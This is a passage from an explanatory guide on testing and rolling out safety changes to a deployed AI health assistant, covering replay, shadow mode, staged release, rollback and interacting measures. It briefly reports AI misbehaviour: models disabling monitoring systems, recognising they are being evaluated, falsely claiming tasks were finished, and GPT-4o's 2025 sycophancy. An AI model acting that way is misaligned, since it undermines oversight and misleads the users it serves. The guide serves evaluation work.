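If the health assistant can order medicines, a replay must not send real orders. But without replies from the pharmacy, the candidate may behave unrealistically. Williams and colleagues dealt with this by having another language model imitate the tools, and tested it on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI staff. The simulator could look at the original conversation, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool replies, and read-only versions of network services.

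A judge model was then used to pick out the real ending of each task from the replayed one. With a basic simulator, it picked the replay 11.6% of the time. With all the additions, this rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing. The researchers reached that rate after tuning the prompts of both the simulator and the judge over eight rounds. The rate was lower for later releases, at 42% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.6% for GPT-6 Astra.

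Replay with tools can also look like a test to the model. The evidence for ordinary chats is reassuring. When GPT-5.2 had to classify transcripts, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with nearly 100% of conventional tests. But when OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with Astra, the model's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of them, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. The comparison is imperfect because several models had produced that traffic and the rate varies between models. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate on the same replays was only 2.8%.

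In this replay, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, such as disabling a monitoring system, and Sol received 73. A difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. The gap was about the same after OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model mentioned being evaluated. That makes it less likely that awareness of being evaluated explains the improvement, but the models could have been aware without writing it down.

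### Replay without private logs

An owner launching a first assistant has no past conversations to replay, and outside auditors rarely get access to anyone's. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated their test with 100,000 conversations from the public WildChat collection. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The WildChat forecasts correctly picked the better of two models 63.9% of the time, somewhat better than the 50% expected from guessing.

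In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended this to five models. The replays reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at close to its real rate, although the conversations dated from 2023 and 2024. But 5% of the forecasts were wrong by a factor of more than 11. Errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents' work, such as claiming to have finished a task. WildChat contains few agent tasks, and about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages. Public data may therefore be a reasonable start for testing a simple chat assistant, but it is a poor basis for judging one that can place orders.

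### Applying replay to a single safety measure

Williams and colleagues tested new models, so it is only inferred that their method would also work for one added safety measure, such as the line about poisons. There are good reasons to expect it to, because the weights stay the same and users are less likely to change what they ask in response to one new line than to a new model. But the effect of one line may be much smaller than the method's typical error.

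The owner can reduce this problem by replaying the same conversations with both the baseline and the candidate. If the simulation makes both systems misbehave half as often as they really do, the ratio between them is still correct. OpenAI made this kind of comparison in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), predicting that the new model would produce about 40% more forbidden sexual content than GPT-5.5 and about 40% fewer bad answers on mental health. OpenAI used a significance level of 10% without correcting for the number of categories, so it would expect about one false alarm for every ten categories that had not changed.

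Replay, like a test of a filter on stored text, can't show how the parent would have responded to a new answer. Williams and colleagues regenerated only one answer per conversation because simulating more had not improved their estimates in early experiments. Later messages would matter more when testing an instruction that makes the assistant ask more questions before it gives a dose.

### Shadow mode

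Unlike replay, shadow mode shows how the candidate handles live questions, the current state of its tools and real server load, while users see only the baseline's answers. Zhou recommends it for high-risk medical uses because the owner can check accuracy without endangering patients.

*Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) tested new versions of embodied agents, AI systems that control machines such as robots, first in a sandbox and then in shadow mode. Per run, shadow mode revealed an average of 17 departures from policy and 8 cases of unstable repeated attempts that the sandbox had missed. The unstable attempts appeared only under live timing. A chat assistant depends less on timing, so the gain there may be smaller.

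Shadow mode poses small risks to users. The owner has to store and read private messages, and a careless set-up could let the candidate's tool calls take effect. A second model roughly doubles the computing needed if it answers every message, and it could slow the real answers if it shares their servers. Testing a filter this way takes much less computing, because the filter only has to score each message.

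### Staged release with a comparison group

A staged release is the first step that shows how people respond to the new answers, and the first in which a mistake by the candidate can hurt a user.

For a fair comparison, the owner should randomly assign users to the baseline or the candidate and run both over the same days. A wave of flu that brings more questions about children's fevers would then affect both groups. The owner should assign by user rather than by message, because a parent who got answers from both versions in one conversation would belong to neither group.

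A comparison group does not remove every effect of changing traffic. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) points out that a trial period can fall in the middle of a shift. A filter that does well during the flu wave may do worse in hay-fever season, when parents ask about different medicines.

*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) suggests using a changed prompt for 5–10% of traffic and watching errors, delays and user feedback for 24 to 48 hours. For the health assistant, this would cover about 1,700 to 6,700 messages, including two to seven harmful requests. That is enough to catch a badly broken instruction, but not to show that the change makes the assistant safer.

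Longer trials give better evidence, but they leave the comparison group without the protection for longer. If 10% of users went without the new output filter for a month, about 95 harmful messages that it would have caught would get through. When replay and shadow mode have already shown that a filter works and rarely misfires, a short trial is probably the better choice.

### Monitoring and withdrawal

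After full release, the owner can count failures across all of the million messages a month. This may reveal new attacks, unannounced changes to a rented model, and harms too rare to appear in the trial. But every user is now exposed to the change, and there is no longer a comparison group. The owner could keep one by leaving 1% of users on the old version, though about ten harmful messages a month would then go unfiltered.

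Monitoring also shows whether earlier forecasts were accurate. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI used a simulation to predict more serious misbehaviour in coding than from GPT-5.5, and saw an increase of similar size when its staff used the model. But it could not fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5, because it had changed the simulation in the meantime. To learn from a forecast, an owner has to keep the old measuring procedure even after building a better one.

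If monitoring finds a serious fault, the owner can withdraw the change, as OpenAI did with an update to GPT-4o in 2025. Withdrawing the change also provides evidence about whether it caused the fault. If vague answers become more common when the owner adds an instruction and less common when the owner removes it, the instruction is probably the cause.

Going back to an earlier version can be difficult. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) explains that an old model may depend on old versions of other parts, such as the index used to search documents, so the owner has to record and restore the whole configuration. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection Against Large Language Model Attacks* (2025) describes a filter platform that makes this easier. Nobody can alter a version after its release, and several versions stay available side by side, so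 the owner can go back just by sending requests to the earlier one.

Even a prepared withdrawal can fail. In the experiments with embodied agents, withdrawal succeeded in about 78% of attempts when the sensors were noisy, though each run included only 12 attempts. A withdrawal also can't undo what has already happened. For example, a parent may have acted on the wrong dose, or a pharmacy may have shipped an order.

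### Plans that fix changes and tests in advance

At each of these stages, someone has to decide whether the result is good enough to continue. A production contract like that of Chishti and colleagues sets the standard in advance, but the owner can still loosen it when a launch is late.

Medical devices in the United States offer a stricter model. A company normally needs new permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This suits software that changes often rather badly. Since a law of December 2022, the FDA can instead approve a **predetermined change control plan** together with the device. The company may then make the changes in the plan without applying again, as long as it follows the plan. The FDA's guidance for devices that use AI, which it made final in December 2024, asks for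 three parts:

- **A description of the modifications.** The company lists the specific changes it intends to make, all of which should keep the device within its intended use.
- **A modification protocol.** It sets out the data, the retraining methods, the tests with their pass marks, and the procedure for releasing an update.
- **An impact assessment.** The company weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and also considers how the changes affect one another and what they do together.

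If a modified version fails the tests in the protocol, the company can't release it under the plan. A significant change outside the plan generally needs a new application.

The health assistant's owner could use the same structure even if the law does not treat the assistant as a medical device. The plan might allow changes to the output filter's threshold if the filter still catches at least 95% of a fixed set of harmful requests and flags at most 0.5% of harmless messages. It could also require a week in shadow mode followed by a release to 5% of users, and set the complaint rate at which the owner must withdraw the change. The doctors who set the test margins could approve these limits in place of a regulator.

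A threshold fits such a plan well because the owner can say in advance what it will alter. Safety retraining fits less well because it can affect answers on any topic, and the plan can only set tests for effects that somebody expected. An urgent repair may not fit at all. If someone finds a new way to get instructions for poisons, the right response may be a kind of change the plan doesn't cover. The owner could prepare by including in the plan a temporary measure that staff may switch on at once and test afterwards, such as blocking a whole category of questions.

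## Safety measures that pass alone and fail together

The FDA expects a company to consider the combined effects of its planned changes, and the health assistant's owner has to do the same. Two safety measures can each pass their tests but do damage when both are in place.

Suppose that 90% of the assistant's answers are useful. The owner tests an output filter that blocks answers containing lethal doses, and the share falls to 89.5%. A colleague separately tests an instruction to warn parents about overdoses, and the share again falls to 89.5%. Both losses are within a margin of 1 percentage point. But the warnings often mention the dose at which paracetamol becomes dangerous, so the filter blocks many of them:

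| Useful answers | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| **Without the filter** | 90% | 89.5% |
| **With the filter** | 89.5% | 86% |

An **interaction** is the difference between the effect of two changes together and the sum of their separate effects. Here the separate losses add up to 1 point but the total loss is 4, so 3 points come from the combination. The same figure comes from comparing what the instruction costs with the filter and without it:

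(86 − 89.5) − (89.5 − 90) = −3

The number of possible combinations doubles with each measure that the owner can switch on or off. Five such measures form 10 pairs and 2⁵ = 32 combinations of settings. An owner who adds them one by one sees only six of the 32, including the original system.

### The cost of measuring an interaction

An interaction takes more tests to measure than a single effect because it involves four versions of the system instead of two. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, gives the calculation. Let N be the total number of answers and σ the standard deviation of their scores. To measure one effect, the tester takes half of the answers from each version, and the standard error of the difference is

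√(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N

To measure an interaction, the tester takes a quarter of the answers from each of the four versions, and the standard error is

√(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N

The error in estimating the interaction is twice as large as the error in estimating one measure's effect, so the same precision takes four times as many answers. For the health assistant, detecting a 3-point loss from one measure with 80% power takes about 3,500 answers, while detecting the 3-point interaction takes about 14,000.

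The figure of 16 in the post's title assumes that the interaction is half as large as the single effect. In that case, a test with 80% power for the single effect has 10% power for the interaction, and the interaction estimates that reach significance are on average more than three times too large. Harmful interactions between safety measures can be much larger relative to the single effects. In the example, the interaction is six times as large as either single effect.

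The owner can often avoid the larger, four-way test. To find out whether the finished system is good enough, the owner only has to compare it with the original, and about 1,000 answers from each will usually reveal a drop from 90% to 86%. The owner needs the four-way test only to work out how much of the loss comes from combining the measures.

### How often changes interact

In ordinary software, interactions between changes seem to be rare. Microsoft runs hundreds of A/B tests a day, in which it randomly gives some users a changed version of a product and compares them with the rest. Most users are in several tests at once. Two tests would conflict if, for example, one made an advertisement's text red and the other made its background red.

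Microsoft's *A/B Interactions* describes a search for such conflicts in four major products, covering every pair of tests and every metric for one day in each product. The search found no interactions in three products. In the fourth, about 1 in 50,000 combinations of a test pair and a metric showed one, and none of these turned a significant benefit into a significant harm. The analysis could have missed small interactions, but these would seldom change whether a feature is released.

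Changes to a language model are more likely to conflict, because each round of retraining can alter the same weights. Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses at Odds*, trained six small open-weight models with one safety measure and then another. They used two methods each for reducing harmful answers, removing private information and reducing bias, which gave 144 ordered pairs. In 57 of these, the second measure reduced its own target risk but weakened the protection from the first. The researchers measured the damage as

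share of the first gain lost = (r₂ − r₁) / (r₀ − r₁)

where r₀, r₁ and r₂ are the levels of the first risk before any measure, after the first and after the second.

The 57 conflicts include some tiny ones, since any increase counted as a conflict. In 31 of them, the model lost more than a tenth of the gain from the first measure. The researchers trained each pair only once, so chance may explain some of the smaller losses. But a type of safety training that exposes the model to simulated attacks undid 19% to 72% of the earlier reduction in bias in all 12 cases where it came second, which is too consistent for chance to explain.

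Otherwise, the results depended heavily on the model and the order. Removing private information after ordinary safety training erased 70% of a small Gemma model's safety gain, but the same sequence made a larger Gemma model safer. On a small Llama model, another method of removing information undid 31% of the safety gain when applied second, but the reverse order harmed neither protection. Scores on a general knowledge test mostly stayed close to those of the original models, so that test would not have revealed the conflicts.

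For six of the conflicts, Meng and colleagues repeated the second round of training with a penalty for reversing the internal changes that supported the first protection. This removed all or nearly all of the loss, and the second measure kept at least about 97% of its benefit. An owner needs access to the model's weights and internal states to use this method.

Even a change made purely to save money can undo a safety measure. In *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024) tested 417 combinations of editing, unlearning and compression, which makes a model cheaper to run. Compression often weakened edits and made unlearning harder. In many combinations, the order in which the changes were applied greatly affected whether the edits worked but barely affected the model's score on a general knowledge test.

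Measures around the model may interfere with each other less. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) tested four defences against attackers who plant false information in an AI agent's memory. On harmless conversations, all four together gave the same accuracy as one of them alone, and they increased the text the model had to process by 4.5%, the sum of their separate increases. This is weak evidence that such defences rarely interact, because two of them never blocked anything and a third blocked only three messages per run.

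The four defences failed at first when combined, because of an ordinary programming mistake. Bhowmik had wrapped each defence around the next, so one of them could no longer reach the stored memories and produced an error on every question. It did not have this problem when used alone. The crash was easy to notice, but a failure that produced no error could have been mistaken for a valid result.

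### GPT-4o, April 2025

In two well-documented cases, an AI company released changes that had passed their tests, and users then noticed that the system had got worse. None of the changes was a safety measure, but an owner who adds safety measures could make the same mistakes.

The first case is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT used at the time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that engineers often test many small training adjustments separately, then combine them into one model and evaluate it for release. This update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One of them added a reward signal (a score used in training to favour some answers over others) based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

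Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. OpenAI has not given the strength of each signal, but a made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, while two new signals each score the flattering answer 0.6 points higher. Adding either new signal leaves the frank answer 0.4 points ahead, but adding both puts the flattering answer 0.2 points ahead, so training pushes the model towards flattery.

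OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable.

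OpenAI had tested the combined model before release. The model did well on standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, which also contributed to the failure. The user trial may have favoured sycophancy, since people sometimes give better ratings to answers that agree with them.

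How much the combination contributed is less certain. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and gives no results for models trained with one of the changes left out. Afterwards it began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to let experts' doubts block a launch even when the metrics look good.

### Claude Code, March to April 2026

The second case involves Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. After weeks of complaints about its quality, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced them to three changes:

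| Change | In effect | Purpose | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Shorter waits | Users preferred better answers |
| Deleting old reasoning after an hour without activity | 26 March to 10 April | Faster, cheaper restarts | A bug deleted it again at every later turn |
| Instruction limiting the length of answers | 16 to 20 April | Less text | Worse code |

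Going by these dates, only the first two changes were ever in effect together, although InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes all three as overlapping. The changes looked like one general decline because they affected different users at different times. At first, Anthropic could not easily tell the complaints from normal variation in feedback, and its own tests did not reproduce the problems.

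Unrelated changes made the second fault harder to find. Anthropic was running an experiment on its internal servers, and a change in how the program displayed reasoning suppressed the fault in most sessions. The fault had already passed several human and automated code reviews and automated tests. Engineers needed more than a week to identify it.

The third change is the closest to a safety retrofit because it added one line to the system prompt. The line limited final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more, and text between tool calls to 25 words. Anthropic tested it for several weeks and found no regression. After releasing it, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

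Anthropic says the line hurt coding quality in combination with other changes to the prompt. It gives no figure for the line by itself, so the size of the interaction is unknown. The loss may have existed throughout the weeks of testing, on tasks the narrower tests did not cover.

After Anthropic announced it had removed the line, a Reddit user reported that the prompt still contained instructions to be brief, according to InfoQ. A record of the full prompt would show whether such instructions remained.

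### What testing one change at a time misses

If the health assistant's owner adds the filter first and then tests the instruction with the filter in place, useful answers fall from 89.5% to 86%. This drop exceeds the instruction's 1-point margin, so the owner discovers the conflict before any parent encounters it. Step-by-step testing is good at catching conflicts between a new measure and those already in the system.

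However, adding the measures one at a time makes the second one look solely responsible for the failure. If the owner had added the instruction first, the filter would have failed instead. Neither measure is faulty by itself, and the best fix may be to let the filter pass overdose warnings.

Step-by-step testing doesn't catch the conflict if two teams work in parallel. Each team compares its own measure with the same original system, finds a loss of half a point and approves the release. To prevent this, the owner can require every candidate to include all changes other teams have approved since its last test. If two measures are ready on the same day, somebody has to test them together.

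An old measure can also become harmful without failing any test. Suppose the owner once added an instruction to recommend a doctor for every fever, because the model then in use was too reassuring. A newer model gives sensible advice about fevers, but the old instruction now makes it send thousands of parents to a doctor needlessly. The baseline and every later candidate contain that instruction, so comparing them doesn't reveal its effect. Anthropic has told its developers to restrict prompt changes written for one model to that model.

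### Small losses that add up

A non-inferiority margin allows each change to make the system slightly worse. If the margin is 1 point, ten successive changes can lower the share of useful answers from 90% to 80% even though all ten passed. The health assistant would then give 100,000 more poor answers a month.

Drug researchers call this kind of decline bio-creep. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated it for software that diagnoses a disease. The software was scored separately on the share of sick people and the share of healthy people it identified correctly. The margin was 5 points on each score. Every new version was 2.5 points worse on one score and 1.25 points better on the other, and the score that got worse alternated from version to version.

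Each version was acceptable compared with the one before because it was within the margin on one score and better on the other. But every two updates lowered both scores by 1.25 points, so twenty updates would lower each by 12.5 points. In the simulation, comparing each candidate only with the latest version consistently allowed this decline, while requiring it to be acceptable compared with every previously approved version prevented it.

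The owner should therefore compare candidates with a fixed early baseline as well as with the current system. The early baseline is not enough by itself, because if the assistant has since improved from 90% to 95%, a candidate could lose almost all of that gain and still pass. In another simulation, where the versions improved at first and then alternately declined and improved, Feng and colleagues found that comparing only with the first version worked about as badly as approving everything. Adding the best version so far as a third comparison would solve this.

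The owner also has to keep the early baseline running, with its old model, instructions and filters. If a provider withdraws the model, the owner can still regrade its stored answers alongside the candidate's, but can't ask it new questions.

Some slow declines seem to have no single cause. In October 2025, the team behind OpenAI's programming assistant Codex investigated reports that it was getting worse and found no large fault that explained them. Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, attributes the reports to a combination of gradual shifts in behaviour and several smaller problems.

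### False alarms from several filters

False alarms can add up in the same way. Suppose the owner installs five filters for five different dangers, and each wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless messages, the limit in the change plan. If their mistakes are independent, the share of harmless messages that at least one filter flags is

1 − 0.995⁵ ≈ 2.5%

The health assistant would then interrupt about 24,700 harmless messages a month instead of about 5,000. In a harmless conversation of ten messages, the chance of at least one false alarm would rise from 5% to 22%, again if mistakes are independent. These increases would happen even though each filter met its own limit, so the plan also needs a limit for all the filters together.

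The total is lower if the filters tend to make the same mistakes, and it would be 0.5% if they all flagged exactly the same harmless messages. The owner can measure the actual total by running all five on the stored log.

The memory experiments show how a low error rate per memory can affect many questions. One defence rejected only 2.2% of the memories it checked, but each question drew on ten memories, so 14.9% of questions lost at least one. If the rejections had been independent of each other, the figure would have been about 20%. A reviewer found good reason for only 2 of 50 sampled rejections. Accuracy did not measurably fall, probably because most of the rejected memories were not needed for a correct answer.

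### Removing one part at a time

**Ablation** means removing one part of a system to measure what it does. With five measures, the owner tests the full system and five versions that each lack one measure, instead of all 32 possible combinations. Ablation can reveal an old instruction that has become harmful, because it compares the system with and without that instruction.

Adding these results together can mislead the owner. In the example with the filter and the instruction, removing either one raises the share of useful answers from 86% to 89.5%, a gain of 3.5 points. Two such gains would make 7 points, but removing both measures gains only 4. The owner should remove one, then test again before deciding about the other.

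Ablation can also make a useful measure look worthless. If two filters catch the same harmful requests, removing either one changes nothing, but removing both lets all those requests through.

Bhowmik used a similar method to correct a result from an earlier version of the study, which had found that one memory defence lowered accuracy by 4.4 points. The system with the defence had also used a different model to write its answers. Changing the model without adding the defence lowered accuracy by 2.9 points, and the remaining 1.5 points were too few to distinguish from chance.

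Removing a line from the instructions takes seconds, and the owner can do it in a test system without exposing users to danger. Removing an early round of retraining is much harder, because the owner has to repeat every later round without it. In an emergency, the owner can leave these removal tests, called ablations, until after the release. Anthropic now plans to continue ablations for each line of Claude Code's prompt, and to run a broad set of tests on each model whenever the prompt changes.

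### Keeping some users on the old version

A held-back group is a set of users who get none of the changes for a fixed period. Spotify's *What is a Cumulative Holdback Evaluation?* recommends comparing this group with everyone else, because the results of separate tests cannot simply be added together. Spotify's *Lesson 4* explains that, at the end of the period, the owner tests all the changes on that group at once to measure their combined effect.

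This method can detect small losses that add up slowly and interactions that no one thought to look for, but it doesn't identify which change is responsible. A group with 1% of the health assistant's users would send about 10,000 messages a month. If people graded all the answers, the 95% interval for the share of useful ones would extend about 0.6 percentage points each way, which is narrow enough to detect a total loss of 4 points.

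Withholding safety measures from a group of users is harder to justify than withholding a new menu, because some harmful requests would go unfiltered and a parent in the group would miss any improvement in the advice about overdoses. The owner could instead withhold only changes unrelated to safety, or run the old version in shadow mode on a sample of current messages.

Random assignment can also measure interactions directly. If the owner gives each of two measures to a random half of users, independently of the other, this creates four equal groups, and the owner can estimate both separate effects and the interaction from the same month of traffic. *Multi-Experiment Analysis* (Hosseini, 2026) describes a method for estimating the effect of any combination of changes, even when the tests overlap only partly. But a quarter of the health assistant's users would have neither measure, and they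 would send about 250 harmful requests a month. When the danger is serious, replaying stored conversations with all four versions is better.

### Spacing changes apart

Leaving time between changes makes it easier to tell which one caused a problem, but only if the gap is longer than it takes to notice and explain a fault. Anthropic's three changes to Claude Code were about three weeks apart. Anthropic took almost five weeks to reverse the first, so the second arrived while the first was still causing complaints.

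Long gaps also add to the delay of introducing measures one at a time. If five measures were introduced five weeks apart, the last would arrive 20 weeks after the first. Hosseini points out that running tests one after another takes coordination and slows work on a product. Spacing therefore suits changes of tone or layout better than protections against a known danger.

### Testing the whole system

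Every few months, the owner should also compare the complete current system with the early baseline, whether or not a new change is waiting. This test can catch losses that build up gradually, conflicts between different teams' changes, and unannounced changes to a rented model. It doesn't delay releases, but a fault may go unnoticed until the next test.

The GPT-4o case shows that testing the whole system is not enough if the tests leave out the behaviour that changed. *One Risk Down, Another Up* (Meng, Cong and colleagues, 2025) reports 166 checks on 32 models, each with one safety measure, for risks that the measure did not target. In 77% of the checks, the other risk changed significantly, usually for the worse. Some of the increases appeared only when the researchers used attacks designed to extract private data, and not when they asked direct questions. The owner's periodic test should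 therefore include strong attacks, as well as experts who talk to the system and report anything odd.

### When a danger is urgent

Suppose someone publishes a new way to get instructions for poisons from the health assistant. The owner could reasonably add a filter and an instruction on the same day, before measuring how they interact. Each should have its own switch, so that staff can remove one without losing the other. A quick comparison on 1,000 ordinary questions would probably reveal a 4-point loss like the one in the example, and ablation can follow over the following weeks.

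An emergency measure needs a deadline by which someone must test it properly or remove it. Otherwise it may become one of the old instructions that people leave in place, untested, in every later comparison.
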